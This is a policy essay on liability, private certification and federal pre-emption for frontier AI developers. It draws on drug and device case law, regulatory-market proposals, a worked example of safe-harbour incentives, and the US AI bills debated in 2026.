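Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her right forearm in 2000 after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but didn't forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had never passed a clause overriding state requirements for prescription drugs, as it had for medical devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA approval. The majority noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers the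 agency doesn't know about.

*Riegel* gives a device maker a strong reason to do whatever the FDA's strictest review requires. Once the device is approved, the maker has less reason to look for a safer design, because patients can't sue it for not using one. *Wyeth* gives a drug maker a reason to keep looking for dangers and update its label. It may also lead the maker to add so many warnings that doctors stop reading them.

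*Wyeth* is the better precedent for AI because developers learn much about a model after release and can change it quickly. Protection like Medtronic's would make sense only after a very thorough review, and only for the exact version reviewed. METR called its October review of Anthropic relatively lightweight, and nobody should lose the right to sue because of a review like that.

### Regulatory markets

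The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for AI regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the results it wanted, license private regulators that could achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) explain in *Regulatory Markets* how this could work for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license testers whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model couldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would keep checking the testers' work and add more precise requirements as knowledge improved. A tester that fell short could lose its licence.

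Developers could switch between testers to get a lower price or faster service, but every tester would have to achieve the result the government requires. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in testing technology. They doubt that governments could develop such technology themselves, even if they managed to hire good engineers.

The scheme works best when the government can measure results. For example, it could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different private regulators. But nobody can count the biological attacks that a test prevented, so the experts would have to judge the testers' methods instead. A numerical target doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An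 inspector can check those figures easily, but they don't measure how much harm the model does.

Frontier AI may also have too few companies for such a market. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers couldn't support competing regulators. Even with six developers and three testers, each tester would average two clients and could lose half its income by offending one.

### Dean Ball's private governance scheme

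Hadfield and Clark would make developers hire a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by Dean Ball, borrows their idea but makes participation voluntary and offers legal protection as the reward:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards.
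3. A developer chooses a certifier and shows that it meets those standards.
4. The certifier audits the developer every year and can withdraw the certificate.
5. While the certificate lasts, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model can't sue the developer for negligence or under other injury law.
6. The commission audits the certifiers. If it revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

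In the hospital case, the family would have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness. Developers would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil rights laws.

Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection. For example, a full safe harbour might cover only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer would get a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection.

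Some readers of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that the scheme rewards developers for following a process, whatever the outcome. One argued that the threat of liability makes companies think harder about dangers that no standard covers. Ball replied that a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers anyway, and that companies tend to ignore risks on that scale. That may be true of a trillion-dollar disaster, but a large developer could pay $50 million in damages after an attack on a hospital. Ball's full safe harbour would remove liability in cases like this, where it is most likely to make developers more careful.

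### The original SB 813

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813 in 2025 with support from Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Consumer advocates objected that a private company's certificate could defeat an injured person's claim, and legislators removed the defence.

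Removing the defence was right, because there was no evidence that certified models would be safer. But the defence was the main reason for a developer to volunteer for certification. The version that became law sets up a process for writing certifiers' standards, and developers now need another reason to hire a certifier, such as a customer's demand or a legal requirement.

### When a safe harbour lowers care

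A safe harbour can make a developer more careful or less careful, depending on how strict the certificate is and how likely victims are to sue. Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $3 million or $6 million a year on filters to prevent a cyberattack that would cause $500 million in damage. The yearly chance of an attack is 4% with no filters, 2% with the $3 million filters and 1% with the $6 million filters.

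The better filters cost an extra $3 million and prevent another $5 million of harm on average, so a court would expect a reasonable developer to buy them. A developer that does so owes nothing under negligence law. One that doesn't has to pay for the attack if the victims sue:

| Spending on filters | Average harm | Developer's cost if half of victims sue | Developer's cost if a fifth sue |
|---|---|---|---|
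| None | $20 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $3 million | $10 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| $6 million | $5 million | $6 million | $6 million |

If half of victims sue, the developer buys the better filters because that is its cheapest choice. But if a safe harbour requires only the $3 million filters, the developer can cut its total cost from $6 million to $3 million by switching to them, which doubles the average harm to $10 million.

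If only a fifth of victims sue, the developer starts with no filters. The same safe harbour then reduces harm, because the developer can spend $3 million on filters and be fully protected from the $4 million it expects to pay in damages. But no developer would seek a certificate that required the $6 million filters. Apart from any benefit to its reputation, a developer won't pay more for a voluntary certificate than it saves in damages. A strict standard therefore has to be compulsory when lawsuits are rare.

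A presumption of care does less damage when the certificate is too lenient. If half of victims sue and the presumption is overcome in more than 60% of those suits, the developer will still buy the better filters. Victims could overcome it only if they could see the test results and show what the test missed.

### Shopping for the easiest certifier

The strongest objection to both schemes is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier, as the history of private auditing suggests. The first safeguard is to require certifiers to hold a government licence, but the PIP case showed that this works only if officials can recognise a bad certifier. A reader of Hyperdimensional who works in mortgage finance pointed out that bad loans can take years to default. The flaws in a weak AI certificate might likewise go unnoticed until the first serious attack.

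Ball relies most on the threat of revocation. If two developers use a lenient certifier and one of them causes a major accident, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and the other developer also loses its protection. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Officials may hesitate to use a penalty as drastic as revoking a certifier's licence. Ball said revocation would be very expensive for a state, so the harm would have to be quite bad to justify it. If one certifier covered four of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors were reluctant to put KPMG on trial for a similar reason. The commission would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients. Hadfield and Clark would let the government suspend a licence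 or attach conditions to it.

Certifiers could also be liable for careless work. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight.

But too much liability can drive certifiers away. In 2010 Congress removed credit rating agencies' protection from liability for ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let companies quote them, and regulators then waived the requirement to include ratings for some bonds. An AI certifier would also be much smaller than the developers it checked and could not pay for the damage from a major attack. A better rule might make careless certifiers pay up to ten times their fee and require all certifiers to carry insurance for that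 amount.

Taking the choice of certifier away from the developer, which was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, would deal with the problem more directly than any of these safeguards. Ball, Hadfield and Clark all want developers to choose because they think competition will improve testing. A legislature could still let testing companies compete for a place on an official list, then assign each developer a tester from that list. A pass from an assigned tester could reasonably earn the developer a presumption of care, but a full safe harbour would need much better evidence that the tests prevent harm.

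### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, which is called *pre-emption*. Congress can write pre-emption into a statute, as it did for medical devices, or courts can infer it.

Courts have sometimes inferred pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, where Congress seemed to rule it out. The car safety law of 1966 says that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability under state common law, or judge-made law. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda with no driver's airbag, sued the company for not fitting one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her claim was pre-empted because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices. Congress would therefore need to say very clearly which AI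 lawsuits may continue.

Federal law can also pre-empt state safety rules without pre-empting state liability. Federal law controls the radiation safety of nuclear plants, and states can't write their own rules on it. Yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law after plutonium from a nuclear fuel plant contaminated a worker, Karen Silkwood.

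### One national rule or a national minimum

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country, although people elsewhere had no vote on it. State laws could also conflict. If one state required companies to keep users' conversations for three years and another required deletion after six months, no company could obey both for the same conversation. Federal agencies also know more than states do about foreign hackers and biological weapons.

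So far, the burden of different state laws on frontier developers looks modest. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. Only large companies have to comply. The case for a national rule would be stronger if many states required their own tests or licences.

The alternative is a federal minimum that states may exceed. This lets states try out ideas and respond to new dangers while Congress is deadlocked. Illinois, for example, added compulsory audits to the kind of disclosure that California already required. A minimum also makes a mistake in the federal law less harmful, because a state can fill the gap.

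Car pollution law offers a compromise. The Clean Air Act lets California seek a waiver to set stricter limits, which other states can copy, so carmakers face two sets of rules at most. But Congress can revoke these waivers, as it did with several of California's in 2025.

Private certification could also reduce the burden without pre-emption. Hadfield and Clark imagine several governments licensing the same private regulator, each for its own requirements. A developer could then use one tester in California, New York and Illinois, even if each state required a different result.

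### From the June draft to the December bills

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

Congress returned to pre-emption in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's three-year override of state laws on model development would have covered rules on training and evaluation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Three years is a long time to stop states from acting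 on these issues, because at the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can complete would double ten times in that period.

The draft became the original FRONTIER Act in July. Hashim writes that the Act would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but kept other state laws, such as those on child safety.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based partly on information from two Senate aides. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz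 and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks, which were stuck on who should run the safety tests.

The negotiators had not published the bill's text, so its effect on victims was unclear. If the bill let only a federal agency enforce the new duty and also overrode state negligence law, people harmed by AI would be worse off than before.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, the federal government could block a model only if the danger was both catastrophic and imminent, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft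 didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The draft would also have overridden the three states' frontier laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then have strengthened the rules. Hashim still thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

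Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department's export controls on Claude Fable had in practice forced it to withdraw the model from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called this an abrupt, de facto licensing regime and said it showed the urgent need for a federal law.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that pre-emption should be narrow, and that the draft kept state common law on liability and left child protection to the states. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*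 (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the planned revision.

Cimino cited federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents for pre-emption. Silkwood's family could recover damages under state law in the nuclear case, but the Riegels could not in the medical device case. If Anthropic wants to preserve state liability, it should follow the nuclear precedent.

Cimino said that the power to block models needed safeguards against abuse, but that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody could use that power. Mowshowitz argues that the government must be able to stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. Mowshowitz is right about the order for a danger that serious. Requiring the government to justify the decision in court within a few days would limit the abuse that worries Anthropic.

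By early December, the politics had shifted, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal in 2026 | State frontier AI laws | Blocking a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiations, September | Overridden, with the scope unpublished | Government blocks; the company can go to court |
| Anthropic draft, October | Overridden, with revisions promised | Government must persuade a court first |
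| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts, December | Stronger laws remain | Government can block |

A compromise may still bring pre-emption back, because some members of Congress won't support a federal law that leaves every state free to add to it. The Institute for Security and Technology saw a warning sign in one developer's blueprint, which described pre-emption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk. The blueprint also covered liability for severe harms only as a single principle.

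Congress could avoid that imbalance by overriding a state rule only once a federal rule on the same subject takes effect. When federal incident reporting begins, for example, companies could stop filing separate state reports, as long as the states receive the federal ones. State audit laws would remain in force until federal audits began. Claims for damages under state law should continue throughout, because no federal test of AI is yet good enough to replace them.
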